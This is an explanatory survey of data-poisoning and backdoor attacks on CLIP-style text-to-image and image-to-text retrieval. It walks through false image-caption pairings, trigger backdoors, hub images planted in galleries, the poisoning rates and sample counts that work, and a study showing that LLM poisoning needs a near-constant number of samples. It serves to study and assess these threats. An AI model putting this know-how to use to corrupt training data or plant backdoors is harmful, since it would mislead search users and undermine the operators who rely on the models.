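# Cross-modal poisoning of text-to-image and image-to-text retrieval

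## How does a search system match text to images, and where can it be poisoned?

Cross-modal retrieval uses one medium to search another, so a user can type a sentence and get photographs, or submit a photograph and get sentences. These systems usually use a pair of neural networks to turn pictures and texts into lists of numbers, which a computer can compare directly. In cross-modal poisoning, an attacker corrupts the data behind such a system so that searches for a chosen concept return items the attacker wants people to see. For example, a search for sheep might return aeroplanes. In *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Multimodal Encoders*, Yang, He and colleagues (2022) imagine a more harmful case, in which a user asks an image search engine for a child playing with a dog and gets violent or racist pictures.

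Much of this data comes from strangers. Developers gather training examples from the public web, and the collections that people search often contain whatever other users have uploaded. In *Poison once, fool many*, Lazzaro, Mura and colleagues list medical imaging, surveillance, traffic monitoring and news recommendation as uses of text-to-image search. They also note that developers widely rely on networks that anyone, including an attacker, can download.

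### One query, step by step

OpenAI's CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) set the pattern for these systems. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained it on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. CLIP has two encoders, one for images and one for text. Each is a network that turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding. The image and text embeddings have the same length and lie in a shared embedding space, so a program can compare a picture with a sentence directly.

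Suppose a photo site uses CLIP for search. Before anyone types anything, the site runs every image in its gallery (the collection that the system searches) through the image encoder and stores the results. A user then enters "a lamb on the grass". The text encoder turns the sentence into an embedding $q$, and the system computes the cosine similarity between $q$ and the embedding $g$ of each gallery image:

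$$\cos(q,g)=\frac{q\cdot g}{\|q\|\,\|g\|}$$

The numerator multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products, and dividing by the denominator removes the effect of the vectors' lengths. The result depends only on the angle between the embeddings, ranging from 1 when they point the same way to −1 when they point in opposite directions. Some papers instead report the cosine distance, which is one minus this value. The system sorts the gallery by similarity and shows the user the top few images.

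Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Let the query be (0.6, 0.8), and let the gallery hold a sheep at (0.8, 0.6), a dog at (0, 1) and an aeroplane at (1, 0). All four have length 1, so the query's similarity to each picture is their dot product: 0.96 for the sheep, 0.80 for the dog and 0.60 for the aeroplane. An attacker who wants an aeroplane to rank first must turn the query towards the aeroplane, turn the aeroplane towards the query, or add a new picture at a smaller angle to the query than the sheep. Adding a picture requires no change to the encoders. The other two options require changing them, because the encoders determine where each sentence and picture lies, and an outsider does this through the training data.

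Image-to-text search works the same way with the roles exchanged. The system passes the user's picture through the image encoder and ranks a gallery of texts against it. Accuracy differs between the two directions. On Flickr30k, a standard set of captioned photographs, Radford and colleagues found that CLIP ranked a correct caption first for 88.0% of images, but the correct image first for only 68.7% of captions. Part of that gap is probably because each photograph has five captions and any of them counts as correct.

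### What contrastive training rewards

CLIP's encoders learn which images and texts belong together through contrastive training, which pulls the embeddings of paired images and texts together and pushes unpaired ones apart. A batch of $N$ pairs gives $N^2$ combinations of an image and a text. Training treats the $N$ original pairs as correct matches and the rest as incorrect ones. Radford and colleagues used a batch size of 32,768, which gives more than a billion incorrect matches per batch.

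The quantity that training tries to make small, the loss, is a symmetric cross-entropy:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]$$

Here $N$ is the number of pairs in the batch, and $i$ and $j$ index the pairs. The cosine similarity between image $i$ and text $j$ is $s_{ij}$, so $s_{ii}$ is the similarity between image $i$ and its own text. The temperature $\tau$ is a positive number that controls how strongly the loss responds to small differences in similarity. The function $\log$ is the natural logarithm, and $e$ is its base.

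Each fraction lies between 0 and 1 and can be read as a probability. The left-hand fraction gives the probability of matching image $i$ to its own text among all the texts in the batch, and the right-hand fraction gives the probability of matching text $i$ to its own image among all the images. Training therefore consists of many small retrieval tasks in both directions, and "symmetric" means that the two directions count equally.

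A low temperature means a trained model can separate right and wrong answers with small differences in cosine similarity. If an image has a similarity of 0.30 to its own caption and 0.20 to the only other caption in the batch, the left-hand fraction is about 0.81 at a temperature of 0.07, the initial value Radford and colleagues used. They let training adjust the temperature but stopped it from falling below 0.01, where the same gap gives a fraction above 0.9999.

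Nothing in the formula checks whether a caption describes its picture. Image $i$ and text $i$ count as a match because they arrived together. Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, remark that the opposite assumption, that texts from other pairs have nothing to do with the image, is "usually noisy and imperfect". Their own loss replaces the competition across the batch with a separate yes-or-no decision for each combination, but it takes the answers from the same place. Whoever supplies a pair supplies the answer key for it, under either loss. (Which encoder gives way when the answer is false is a separate matter, and a later section takes it up.)

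### Scoring an attack

Papers on these attacks often use two measures, both of which Yang, He and colleagues define. Hit@K is the share of queries for which an attacker-chosen item appears among the first K results. MinRank is the best position that any attacker-chosen item reaches, averaged over the queries. A stronger attack has a higher Hit@K and a lower MinRank.

For example, a gallery might hold two pictures of sheep, two of aeroplanes and one of a dog. An attacker wants queries about sheep to return aeroplanes, and four users search the gallery.

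| Query | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Best aeroplane |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "two lambs on grass" | aeroplane A | sheep A | sheep B | aeroplane B | dog | 1 |
| "a white sheep" | sheep A | sheep B | aeroplane B | dog | aeroplane A | 3 |
| "sheep by a fence" | sheep B | aeroplane A | sheep A | aeroplane B | dog | 2 |
| "a flock in a field" | sheep A | sheep B | dog | aeroplane A | aeroplane B | 4 |

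One of the four lists has an aeroplane in first place, so Hit@1 is 0.25. Three have one in the first three places, so Hit@3 is 0.75. MinRank is (1 + 3 + 2 + 4) / 4 = 2.5.

Hit@10 and MinRank both depend heavily on how many items count as a success. Yang, He and colleagues use a test set of 500 photographs, with 25 in each class. If a system ranked these at random, at least one of the 25 aeroplanes would reach the top ten about 40% of the time, and MinRank would average around 19. For one particular aeroplane, Hit@10 would be 2% and MinRank would average about 250. Scores for retrieving any picture of a class therefore can't be compared directly with scores for retrieving one specific picture, and both need a baseline from an unpoisoned system.

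Papers also use different names for the share of queries on which an attack succeeds. Lazzaro and colleagues call it the attack success rate at K, or ASR@K. Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, report it as R@k, the recall of the attacker's item. Recall at K is also the ordinary measure of search quality, where it counts correct items and a high value is good, so it helps to check whether a table counts the correct items or the attacker's. Careful studies report both attack success and ordinary search quality, because an attack that ruins search in general would soon attract attention. Yang, He and colleagues, for instance, also check that the poisoned model still finds the right images and texts for ordinary queries.

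### Four ways to interfere

An attacker can poison the training data by pairing a real caption with the wrong real image, writing a new caption, or changing an image's pixels. An attacker can also add a crafted item to the gallery without changing the training data.

| Intervention | What the attacker changes | How it reaches the results | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| False pairing | The link between a genuine image and a genuine text | Through training | A way to get pairs into the training data |
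| Altered caption | The wording of a training text | Through training | The same, plus a means of producing plausible captions |
| Altered image | The pixels of a training image | Through training | The same, plus the ability to edit images |
| Planted gallery item | The contents of the gallery | Through the ranking alone | Permission to add items, and usually access to the encoders or a good substitute |

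False pairing is the simplest attack. Yang, He and colleagues attach captions about sheep to photographs of aeroplanes. Each caption and photograph looks normal on its own. Their attacker publishes these pairs, for example on social media, and relies on the model's owner to collect them. The attacker does not know the model's design and plays no part in its training. In one version of the attack, the aim is for sheep queries to return aeroplane photographs that the model never saw in training, so the attacker does not have to add anything to the gallery if it already contains aeroplanes.

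An attacker who alters captions writes text specifically for the attack instead of borrowing existing captions. *ToxicTextCLIP* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons for doing this. First, a borrowed caption also describes the background of its original picture, and those details can conflict with the intended false meaning. Second, suitable captions are scarce. A collection of a million texts contained fewer than 30 for more than half of the classes in ImageNet, a standard catalogue of objects. The paper's method therefore selects captions whose incidental details suit the target class and generates variants of them. Captions can also carry a backdoor trigger, in this case a word or sentence that activates behaviour planted in training. A query containing the trigger returns images of the attacker's class, while other queries work normally. The paper argues that triggers survive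 better in text than in pixels because websites often compress and crop images but leave text unchanged.

The standard example of an altered training image is also a backdoor. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) overlay a small checkerboard square, covering less than 1% of the image, on various photographs and pair each with a caption for their chosen label. After training, the model tends to embed other pictures with the same square near that label's texts. To use this against a search engine, the attacker would still have to get a picture with the square into the gallery or into someone's query.

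These categories overlap. An altered caption or a marked image is normally also part of a false pair, because the text describes something the picture does not show. The categories are named for what the attacker had to make, so a comparison between "text attacks" and "image attacks" may not fully isolate either side.

Gallery poisoning works on a finished system. *Most and Least Retrievable Images in Visual-Language Query Systems*, by Zhu, Ning and colleagues, describes an advertiser who uploads a picture of dog treats to a photo platform. The advertiser first changes the pixels too slightly for a viewer to notice, but enough to move the image's embedding close to those of many unrelated keywords. An item close to many unrelated queries is called a hub. Zhu and colleagues assume that the advertiser knows the encoders completely, which is plausible when a platform uses a public model. Zhang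 and colleagues also consider attackers without that knowledge. These attackers either craft the image on a similar public model and hope that it also works on the target, or send many inputs to the target's encoder and adjust the image based on the responses.

Attackers can also plant texts. *One Single Hub Text Breaks CLIP* (2026) describes a single sentence that matches many images as well as human-written captions do. Some collections store a picture and a text together, so it matters how much of the record the attacker controls. *FAIRP* (2026) examines the narrow case in which the attacker can submit images but cannot change the accompanying text. It studies multimodal RAG (retrieval-augmented generation), in which a model answers questions from the images and texts that a search returns.

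The route also determines how long the damage lasts. An operator who finds a planted image can end the attack by deleting it. Once training has finished, deleting a poisoned pair is not enough alone, because the pair has already altered the encoders, and any site that adopts those encoders is also affected.

### Pre-training and fine-tuning

An attacker can poison training at either of two stages. Pre-training builds the encoders from scratch on a very large dataset, usually collected from the web. Fine-tuning trains existing encoders further on a smaller dataset, often for a particular use. Far more people fine-tune than pre-train, because pre-training requires so much data and computing power.

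The poisoning rate is the number of poisoned pairs (image-text pairs that the attacker has placed in the training data) as a share of all training pairs at the stage attacked, so the same number of poisoned pairs can give very different rates in pre-training and fine-tuning. In one of their standard experiments, Yang, He and colleagues poison the fine-tuning data with 125 pairs, about 0.08% of the total. The same 125 pairs would be roughly 0.00003% of the 400 million used to pre-train CLIP, and an attacker would have to place 320,000 pairs there to reach 0.08%. Publishing pairs on the web, where pre-training data is collected, is easier than getting access to a fine-tuning set, but an attacker who has that access can have a large effect with a handful of pairs because the set is small.

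Papers also make different assumptions about the attacker, even when they all study pre-training. Yao and colleagues assume an attacker who makes between one and 10,000 uploads, doesn't know the model, and can't be sure that any upload will end up in the dataset. *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman, 2023) tests a defence, so it assumes a stronger attacker who controls up to 1% of the data and knows the model's structure and training method.

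### What the first study left open

Carlini and Terzis were the first to poison contrastive training on images and texts. They trained CLIP-style models from scratch on collections of 3 million and 15 million captioned web images. Three false image-caption pairs in the smaller collection were enough to make the model assign a chosen picture to a chosen wrong label in 40% of trials. The researchers argued that developers used unfiltered web data because it was cheap and varied, but that this let anyone who could post a picture online tamper with the resulting model.

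However, they measured classification, testing whether the model gave an image the wrong label, either by comparing the image with a fixed list of label descriptions or through a simple classifier on top of the embeddings. They concentrated on the image encoder and mention only in passing that they had confirmed an attack on the text encoder too.

The condition for a successful attack is different in search than in classification. A classifier mislabels a photograph of a cat as "basketball" if the photograph is more similar to the basketball text than to any other label. A similarity of 0.25 is enough if the next highest is 0.22. In a text-to-image search for basketball, the cat photograph is ranked against other pictures. If the gallery holds fifty real basketball photographs that score 0.30, the cat ranks fifty-first, and a user who looks at only the first ten results never sees it. Users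 also phrase their queries in ways that no fixed list of labels covers. A successful attack on classification therefore left open whether poisoned training could take over a search, and Yang, He and colleagues set out to test that directly.

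## Can false pairings make searches for one concept return another?

False pairings can make searches for one concept return another, at least in small test collections. Yang and colleagues (ICML 2023) trained CLIP to return photographs of aeroplanes for captions about sheep. After the poisoning, 94% of sheep captions returned at least one aeroplane in the first ten results, and search in general worked about as well as before.

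The attack used genuine captions and photographs but paired them falsely. It needs no backdoor trigger, so it affects anyone who describes a sheep in ordinary words, whether they write "sheep" or "lamb".

### How the experiment worked

Yang and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's pre-trained CLIP model with a ViT-B/32 image encoder. Training made ten passes through one of two sets of captioned photographs to which they had added poisoned pairs.

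The first set, Flickr-PASCAL, combines the roughly 159,000 pairs of Flickr30k with half of PASCAL, a collection of 1,000 photographs, 50 in each of 20 classes. Every PASCAL photograph has five captions, so the training half contains 125 captions about sheep. The researchers added 125 poisoned pairs and kept the other 500 PASCAL photographs as the test gallery.

The second set, COCO, has about 123,000 photographs. The researchers added 1,420 poisoned pairs that linked captions about boats to photographs of dogs. The test gallery held 3,900 photographs, 50 from each of 78 classes. COCO photographs often show several objects, but the researchers gave each photograph one label, drawn at random from the objects in it. A photograph labelled "boat" can therefore also show a dog, which makes the COCO scores a little noisier.

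By the paper's definition, the attacker adds poisoned pairs to the clean data without replacing any of it. The model still trains on each sheep caption with its correct photograph, but it also trains on some of those captions paired with aeroplanes. A single false pair might have little effect on how the model matches other captions and photographs. But the 125 mispaired captions share little except sheep, and their photographs share little except aeroplanes, so the easiest way to fit all the false pairs is probably to move the two concepts closer together. That would explain why the attack works on captions and photographs that were not in the training data.

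### One image, one class or several classes

The study tests three versions of the attack. The first links the captions of one class to a single photograph. The second links the captions of one class to the photographs of another, and it succeeds if, for example, new sheep captions return new aeroplane photographs. The third plants two such links in the same round of training.

The table gives the results of the first two versions. In each cell, the first number is the paper's baseline and the second is the score after poisoning.

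| Training set | Captions about | Attacker's target | Hit@1 | Hit@5 | Hit@10 | MinRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr-PASCAL | sheep | one aeroplane photograph | 0.000 → 0.320 | 0.032 → 0.928 | 0.032 → 0.968 | 79.2 → 2.2 |
| Flickr-PASCAL | sheep | aeroplanes as a class | 0.024 → 0.280 | 0.088 → 0.864 | 0.200 → 0.936 | 51.0 → 2.2 |
| COCO | boats | one dog photograph | 0.000 → 0.016 | 0.020 → 0.472 | 0.036 → 0.784 | 153.9 → 12.7 |
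| COCO | boats | dogs as a class | 0.024 → 0.012 | 0.072 → 0.212 | 0.116 → 0.516 | 123.1 → 15.3 |

Planting two links at once did not weaken the first. On Flickr-PASCAL, the sheep-to-aeroplane link still reached a Hit@10 of 0.976. The second link, sofa-to-bird, did much worse, with a Hit@10 of 0.552 and a MinRank of 12.8. On COCO, the boat-to-dog link reached a Hit@10 of 0.604 and the zebra-to-train link reached 0.516. The overall poisoning rate was twice as high in these runs because each link had its own poisoned pairs.

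The table's baseline uses captions drawn at random from the test set, not the sheep or boat captions. About one in twenty PASCAL captions describes an aeroplane and should return one, which raises the baseline. Elsewhere in the paper, Yang and colleagues make a cleaner comparison by giving the same kind of sheep captions to CLIP without fine-tuning. Its Hit@10 for aeroplanes is 0.032, with a MinRank of about 48. For boat captions and dog images on COCO, the figures are 0.140 and 127. By this comparison, the attack is stronger on Flickr-PASCAL than the table suggests and slightly weaker on COCO.

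### Is this more than a broken search engine?

A model could return aeroplanes for sheep simply because training had damaged it and its rankings had become random. The chance level helps to rule this out. If a system ranks $N$ pictures at random and $k$ of them belong to the attacker's class, the expected position of the best-placed one is

$$\frac{N+1}{k+1}$$

For the Flickr-PASCAL gallery this is 501/26, or about 19, the chance level given earlier. A working search engine ranks aeroplanes lower than chance in a search for sheep, which is why CLIP's MinRank was 48 before fine-tuning. Random damage to the model would move that figure towards 19. The poisoned model's MinRank was 2.2, so the poisoning must specifically push aeroplanes towards the top of the results.

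COCO has 50 dogs among 3,900 pictures, so a random ranking would put the first dog at about rank 76 on average. The poisoned model put it at 15.3. But its Hit@1, the share of searches with a dog in first place, was 1.2% (three captions out of 250), about the same as the 1.3% expected by chance. The attack on COCO regularly got dogs onto the first page or two of results but almost never into first place.

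The paper's MinRank also seems to count first place as 0, not 1. In the class-to-class test, the best-ranked aeroplane was in first place for 35 of the 125 sheep captions, in places two to five for 73, in places six to ten for nine, and lower for eight. Even if each of these ranked as high as its group allows, the average counting from 1 would be 2.58, above the reported 2.19. So a MinRank of 2.2 means an average position just below third, and the chance level on the same scale is about 18.

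The results for a single photograph are harder to interpret. By chance, one particular picture would average about 250th place on Flickr-PASCAL and 1,950th on COCO, but the paper's baselines are 79 and 154, much closer to those for a whole class. The scores may count any aeroplane or any dog as a success, as the paper's introduction describes the result as retrieving aeroplane images, in the plural. The target photographs may also just suit many captions, though it would be odd for this to happen on both datasets. Until the scoring is clear, the class-to-class results are the safer evidence.

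### Why the COCO results look weaker

Part of the difference comes from gallery size. The first ten results cover 2% of the Flickr-PASCAL gallery but only about 0.26% of the COCO gallery. Relative to gallery size, the highest-ranked dog on COCO placed slightly higher than the highest-ranked aeroplane on Flickr-PASCAL, and both were in the top 1%. But users look at the first page of results, however large the gallery is, so Hit@10 is closer to what an attacker cares about.

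Genuine matches also take up some of the top places. The COCO gallery has 50 pictures labelled as boats, and if all of them had ranked above every dog, the best dog would have been 51st or lower, but it was around 16th. On Flickr-PASCAL, 25 genuine sheep could have pushed the best aeroplane down to 26th, but it was around third. In both cases the attacker's pictures seem to have ranked among the genuine ones without fully displacing them.

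Hit@K and MinRank both depend only on the highest-ranked target, so a page with one aeroplane and nine sheep has the same Hit@10 as a page with ten aeroplanes. The results therefore show that unwanted pictures can reach the first page, but not how many would appear there. This matters for the scenario that motivated the study, in which hateful images turn up in an innocent search, although a single violent or racist picture may be enough to do harm.

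The attack's effect in a gallery of millions is also hard to predict. If an attacker promotes one photograph, every genuine match that someone uploads competes with it. If the attacker promotes a whole class, a larger gallery adds targets as well as competitors, and results from two small galleries are not enough to tell which effect would be larger.

### How stable are the numbers?

Yang and colleagues repeated the sheep-to-aeroplane attack five times. Hit@10 averaged 0.958 with a standard deviation of 0.017, and MinRank averaged 2.4, so the main finding holds up well. Hit@1 varied more, averaging 0.208 with a standard deviation of 0.065, so the 0.280 in the main table is somewhat higher than a typical run. They report no repeats for COCO.

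Several changes to the set-up made little difference. The attack already worked after one or two epochs. It also worked about equally well on two other versions of CLIP, including one with three times as many parameters. When the researchers kept only one caption for each training photograph, Hit@10 was 0.944 on Flickr-PASCAL and rose to 0.712 on COCO. (They also found that lower poisoning rates can work, that the attack survives when only one of the two encoders can change, and that two simple defences greatly reduce it.)

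### Ordinary searches

To check whether ordinary search still worked, the researchers measured how often the correct partner in a genuine image-text pair appeared in the first ten results. They searched within batches, which is easier than searching the whole gallery.

| Test set | Direction | Clean model | After the class-to-class attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr-PASCAL | text to image | 0.971 | 0.968 |
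| Flickr-PASCAL | image to text | 0.984 | 0.980 |
| COCO | text to image | 0.836 | 0.866 |
| COCO | image to text | 0.911 | 0.935 |

The COCO scores rose by two or three points. False pairs are unlikely to improve a search engine, so differences of this size probably come from chance variation between training runs. The tiny drops on Flickr-PASCAL are therefore weak evidence that false pairs lower scores.

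An average over all classes can also hide damage to a single class. Sheep captions make up 5% of the PASCAL test captions, and boat captions make up just over 1% of the COCO ones. If searches for boats failed completely, the COCO average would fall by only about one point. The overall quality score that an operator would naturally monitor can therefore look normal while one concept is badly affected. On Flickr-PASCAL, the average fell by so little that most sheep captions must still have found their own photographs within the batch, unless other classes happened to improve. This fits with aeroplanes mixing with sheep in the search results rather than replacing them.

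### Some concepts are harder to hijack

Yang and colleagues ran the class-to-class attack on every combination of the 20 PASCAL classes to check that sheep and aeroplanes weren't just a lucky choice. In most cases MinRank was around 10, which is better than the chance level of 19 and much better than an unpoisoned model would normally give an attacker, so the attack clearly generalises. Sheep and aeroplanes were one of the easier pairs, though, with a much stronger result of 2.2. For a typical pair, the attacker's best picture would appear near the bottom of the first page of results.

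The only consistently difficult target was "person". The researchers had trouble making captions from any class return photographs of people. They found that many training images with other labels also show people. One picture labelled as a chair shows several people sitting together, and one labelled as a television monitor shows a man with his laptop. The captions often mention only the people, not the labelled object. The data therefore contains far more genuine pairs about people than the labels indicate, so the false pairs are a smaller share of the pairs from which the model learns about people.

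The scoring may also make "person" look more resistant than it is. If a search for sheep returns a family at a restaurant table, and that picture is labeled "dining table", the test counts a miss even though the attacker got a picture of people. The paper does not separate the two effects.

Later work supports the idea that genuine data can outweigh the poisoned data. In *MP-Nav*, Zhang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2025) warn that an attacker who picks concepts and examples at random can fail for this reason. Their method finds pairs of concepts with similar meanings, then selects robust examples for the false pairs. They report that this makes the class-to-class attack significantly stronger, so a test on randomly chosen classes may underestimate what a careful attacker could do. But similar concepts are often less useful to an attacker. Swapping one breed of dog for another is presumably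 easier than swapping a child's pet for a violent scene, but it does less damage.

### Poisoning one dataset to affect searches of another

In the experiments described so far, the poisoned training data and the test gallery came from closely related sources, but a real attacker might not know which pictures a search engine will hold. Yang and colleagues therefore poisoned a third dataset, Visual Genome, and tested the resulting model on the Flickr-PASCAL gallery.

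The attack is harder to set up on Visual Genome than on the other datasets because its texts describe regions of a picture rather than the whole scene, and it has no class labels. The researchers sorted the pairs by keyword, counting any picture whose text mentioned a sheep, lamb or goat as a sheep, and any whose text mentioned a "plane" or "jet" as an aeroplane. Such a crude method must have mislabelled some pairs.

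The attack worked at least as well as before. Hit@5 rose from a baseline of 0.176 to 0.880, compared with 0.864 when the poison was in Flickr-PASCAL itself. Hit@10 reached 0.960, and MinRank fell from 35 to 2.0. An attacker evidently doesn't need careful labels or any of the pictures in the gallery. But all these datasets contain everyday photographs, and the researchers claim only that the attack transfers between datasets with a similar distribution. A gallery of X-rays or satellite images would be a much harder test.

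The researchers tested query wording less thoroughly. When they lengthened each test caption by repeating it two or three times, Hit@5 fell from 0.920 to about 0.86. Real users are more likely to type one or two words than to repeat a sentence, and the original captions average about nine words, so the study doesn't show how well the attack works on typical short queries.

### Does it work in the other direction?

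All the attack scores so far come from text queries that return images. The training loss treats the two directions equally, so the same false pairs would probably also make a photograph of an aeroplane return captions about sheep. Yang and colleagues did not measure this. They tested image-to-text search only with ordinary queries, to check that it still worked.

Ishmam and Thomas (2024) came closest to a replication in *Semantic Shield*, where they used attacks to test a defence. They linked photographs of dogs to captions about boats, as Yang and colleagues had done in COCO, and used the same poisoning rate of 0.24%. But their model's image encoder had been trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs rather than CLIP's 400 million pairs, and they trained it together with a separate text encoder for 30 epochs.

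Without a defence, Hit@1 was 18% on COCO, Hit@5 was 57% and Hit@10 was 82%. On Flickr30k, at a lower poisoning rate of 0.065%, the figures were 29%, 57% and 82%. Ishmam and Thomas define the goal as getting boat captions to return dog photographs, but they describe using 100 poisoned images as queries, so these scores apparently measure image-to-text search. If so, they are the best evidence here that false pairings can also redirect searches that start from a picture. On COCO, the share of ordinary text-to-image queries with the right picture in the first ten results fell only from 75.1% to 74.7%.

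I would not lean on the exact figures.

A Hit@5 of 57.20% is impossible with 100 queries unless the score averages several runs, and the same 57.20% appears for both datasets. Planting a second false link alongside the first raised Hit@1 for dogs and boats on COCO from 18% to 77%, but Yang and colleagues report no comparable increase. These scores have no unpoisoned baseline, so it is unclear how much of each is due to the attack.

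Other work on the image-to-text direction relies on triggers. *BadCM* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) defines attacks in both directions, including one in which searching with a picture that contains a hidden mark returns texts the attacker chose. This attack suits someone who controls the query, but it would not affect the general public as a false link between sheep and aeroplanes does.

### From fine-tuning to pre-training

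Yang and colleagues poisoned only the fine-tuning stage. Their model had already learned about sheep and aeroplanes from CLIP's original data, and ten epochs on a small poisoned dataset were enough to link the two. This is a realistic threat to anyone who fine-tunes CLIP on web data, but the experiment does not show whether the attack would work on a model trained from scratch.

Yao and colleagues provide a partial answer. As a baseline for their own method, they reran the single-image attack during pre-training, with a million pairs from each of two web datasets and a different type of image encoder. They gave each of 24 photographs 35 false captions. The attack succeeded for 15 photographs on one dataset and 16 on the other. These models were much weaker than OpenAI's CLIP, which learned from 400 times as many pairs.

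However, Yao and colleagues scored this attack as classification and did not check whether the photographs would outrank genuine pictures in a search. The retrieval scores in their paper come from backdoor attacks, in which the query contains a trigger. For false pairings without triggers, therefore, the fine-tuning experiments measure search results directly, but the pre-training experiment measures only whether the model mislabels a picture.

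## How few poisoned pairs are enough?

About 50 poisoned pairs, or 0.03% of a training set of roughly 161,000, were enough to raise an image of an aeroplane to around seventh place in searches for sheep. In a much larger dataset, such as CLIP's 400 million pairs, 50 might also be enough if the number needed stays the same, but an attacker would need 120,000 if the share stays the same. The retrieval experiments show some of the factors that determine which is true, but they don't settle the question.

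### From pairs to percentages

Flickr30k has 158,915 pairs, and the training half of PASCAL adds about 2,500. Yang and colleagues poisoned this set with 25 photographs of aeroplanes, each with five captions about sheep:

$$\frac{25\times 5}{158{,}915+2{,}499+125}=\frac{125}{161{,}539}\approx 0.077\%$$

They round this to 0.08%. COCO has 616,767 pairs, of which the test gallery takes up about 19,500. The poison there was 284 photographs with five captions each:

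$$\frac{284\times 5}{597{,}267+1{,}420}=\frac{1{,}420}{598{,}687}\approx 0.24\%$$

The researchers also varied the poisoning rate. Higher rates made the attack stronger on both datasets, but even a low rate had a large effect. On Flickr-PASCAL, poisoning 0.03% of the training pairs lowered MinRank to about 6, and poisoning 0.08% lowered it to 2.2. They don't give the number of pairs for the lower rate, but 0.03% of this training set is 48 pairs, or about ten photographs with five captions each.

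Even fewer poisoned pairs may have worked in the test with one caption per photograph, which shrank the training set to about 32,400 pairs. If the researchers kept the poisoning rate at 0.08%, they used only 25.

These rates make the poison look more diluted than it was. The 125 false sheep pairs competed mainly with other pairs about sheep, and PASCAL supplied only 125 of those. Flickr30k must contain more, but nobody has counted how many because its photographs have no class labels. The false pairs could therefore have made up as much as half of the training pairs about sheep.

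### Budgets in a million pairs

Yao and colleagues trained CLIP-style models from scratch on a million pairs. To tie one photograph to a false class, they used 35 captions, or 0.0035% of the data. Adding more captions per photograph brought little further gain. They attacked 24 photographs, and if all of these were in the same training run, as the set-up suggests, a person inspecting the dataset would face 840 poisoned pairs, or 0.084% of the data.

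In the trigger attacks on the CC3M dataset, 50 to 75 poisoned samples (0.005% to 0.0075%) pushed Hit@5 above 80%, compared with 2.6% without an attack. On the YFCC dataset, the attacks needed 75 samples when the trigger was a word and 250 (0.025%) when it was a sentence. Yao and colleagues attribute this to YFCC's noisier captions, which make any association, including a false one, harder to learn.

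For misclassification, an easier goal, the three false pairs that Carlini and Terzis used were only 0.0001% of their data.

### How much training does the attack need?

In Yang and colleagues' experiments, the poisoning needed only one or two epochs, or passes through the training data, to work. They trained in batches of 128 pairs, so on Flickr-PASCAL only about one batch in ten contained a poisoned pair. By the end of the first epoch, the model had trained on each of the 125 poisoned pairs once, spread over some 1,260 updates. Further training made the results fluctuate but did not remove the effect, presumably because every epoch included the poisoned pairs again.

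Starting from CLIP probably helps a model learn the poison quickly, but models trained from scratch also learned it early. In the CC3M experiments by Yao and colleagues, the attack on single photographs succeeded for half its targets by the second epoch, and the trigger attacks passed 40% Hit@1 within two or three epochs. Cutting training short is therefore unlikely to prevent the attack.

### Does the count matter, or the share?

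Yang and colleagues tested whether dataset size affects the attack by cutting COCO's training data to half and then a quarter of its full size. They kept the poisoning rate at 0.24% and found no relation between dataset size and attack strength.

The experiment kept the poisoning rate fixed, so the number of poisoned pairs shrank with the dataset, from 1,420 in the full set to about 710 in the half and 355 in the quarter. The results therefore don't show that 1,420 pairs would work in a dataset of any size. Testing that would mean keeping the same 1,420 pairs and adding more clean data. In a dataset a hundred times the size of COCO, those pairs would be 0.0024% of the total, a hundredth of the rate tested.

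The result is less surprising if we count training steps. At a fixed poisoning rate, the average batch contains the same mixture of clean and poisoned pairs whatever the size of the dataset. Ten epochs on a quarter of COCO involve as many batches as two and a half epochs on all of it, and the attack on the full dataset was already working by that point.

Yao and colleagues also held the rate fixed while changing the dataset size. This time, success rose quickly once the number of poisoned samples was large enough, then levelled off. They take this as evidence that the number of samples drives the attack. The two results are compatible if 355 pairs were already enough to reach the plateau. However, a larger dataset also means more clean data, more training steps and probably a better model. In *BadCM*, Zhang and colleagues found that attacks tended to succeed more often on models that were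 better at ordinary retrieval, so some of the rise could come from better encoders.

The cleaner experiment has been done on language models. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) describes fine-tuning on 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. At every size, the attack passed 80% success with between 50 and 90 poisoned samples, so the share needed fell from at least 5% to less than 0.1%. With 1,000 examples, the number needed ranged from 20 to 90 depending on the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the model.

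I expect this to carry over better to trigger attacks than to false pairings. If the trigger is a rare word, adding clean data adds almost no examples of that word with its ordinary meaning, so little contradicts the poison. But if the attack targets a common word like "sheep", ten times as much clean data brings roughly ten times as many genuine pictures of sheep, and each one moves captions about sheep back towards the right images. The difficulty Yang and colleagues had with "person" fits this. For false pairings, then, the useful number may be the ratio of false to genuine pairs about the chosen concept, rather than the count or the overall rate. None of these retrieval studies varied that ratio while holding everything else fixed.

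### Why a 5% attack can use fewer pairs than a 0.24% one

*BadCM* uses a default poisoning rate of 5%, about twenty times the rate Yang and colleagues used on COCO. The higher rate can still mean fewer poisoned pairs, because one of the *BadCM* datasets, IAPR-TC, has only 20,000 pairs in total. Even if all of them were used for training, 5% would be 1,000 pairs, compared with 1,420 in the COCO experiment.

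At web scale, poisoning 5% of the pairs would be out of reach for almost anyone, since it would mean poisoning 20 million of CLIP's 400 million pairs. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) cites an estimate that poisoning 0.01% of a web-scale dataset costs about $10 and poisoning 0.1% costs about $10,000. It describes poisoning 5% to 10% as extremely costly.

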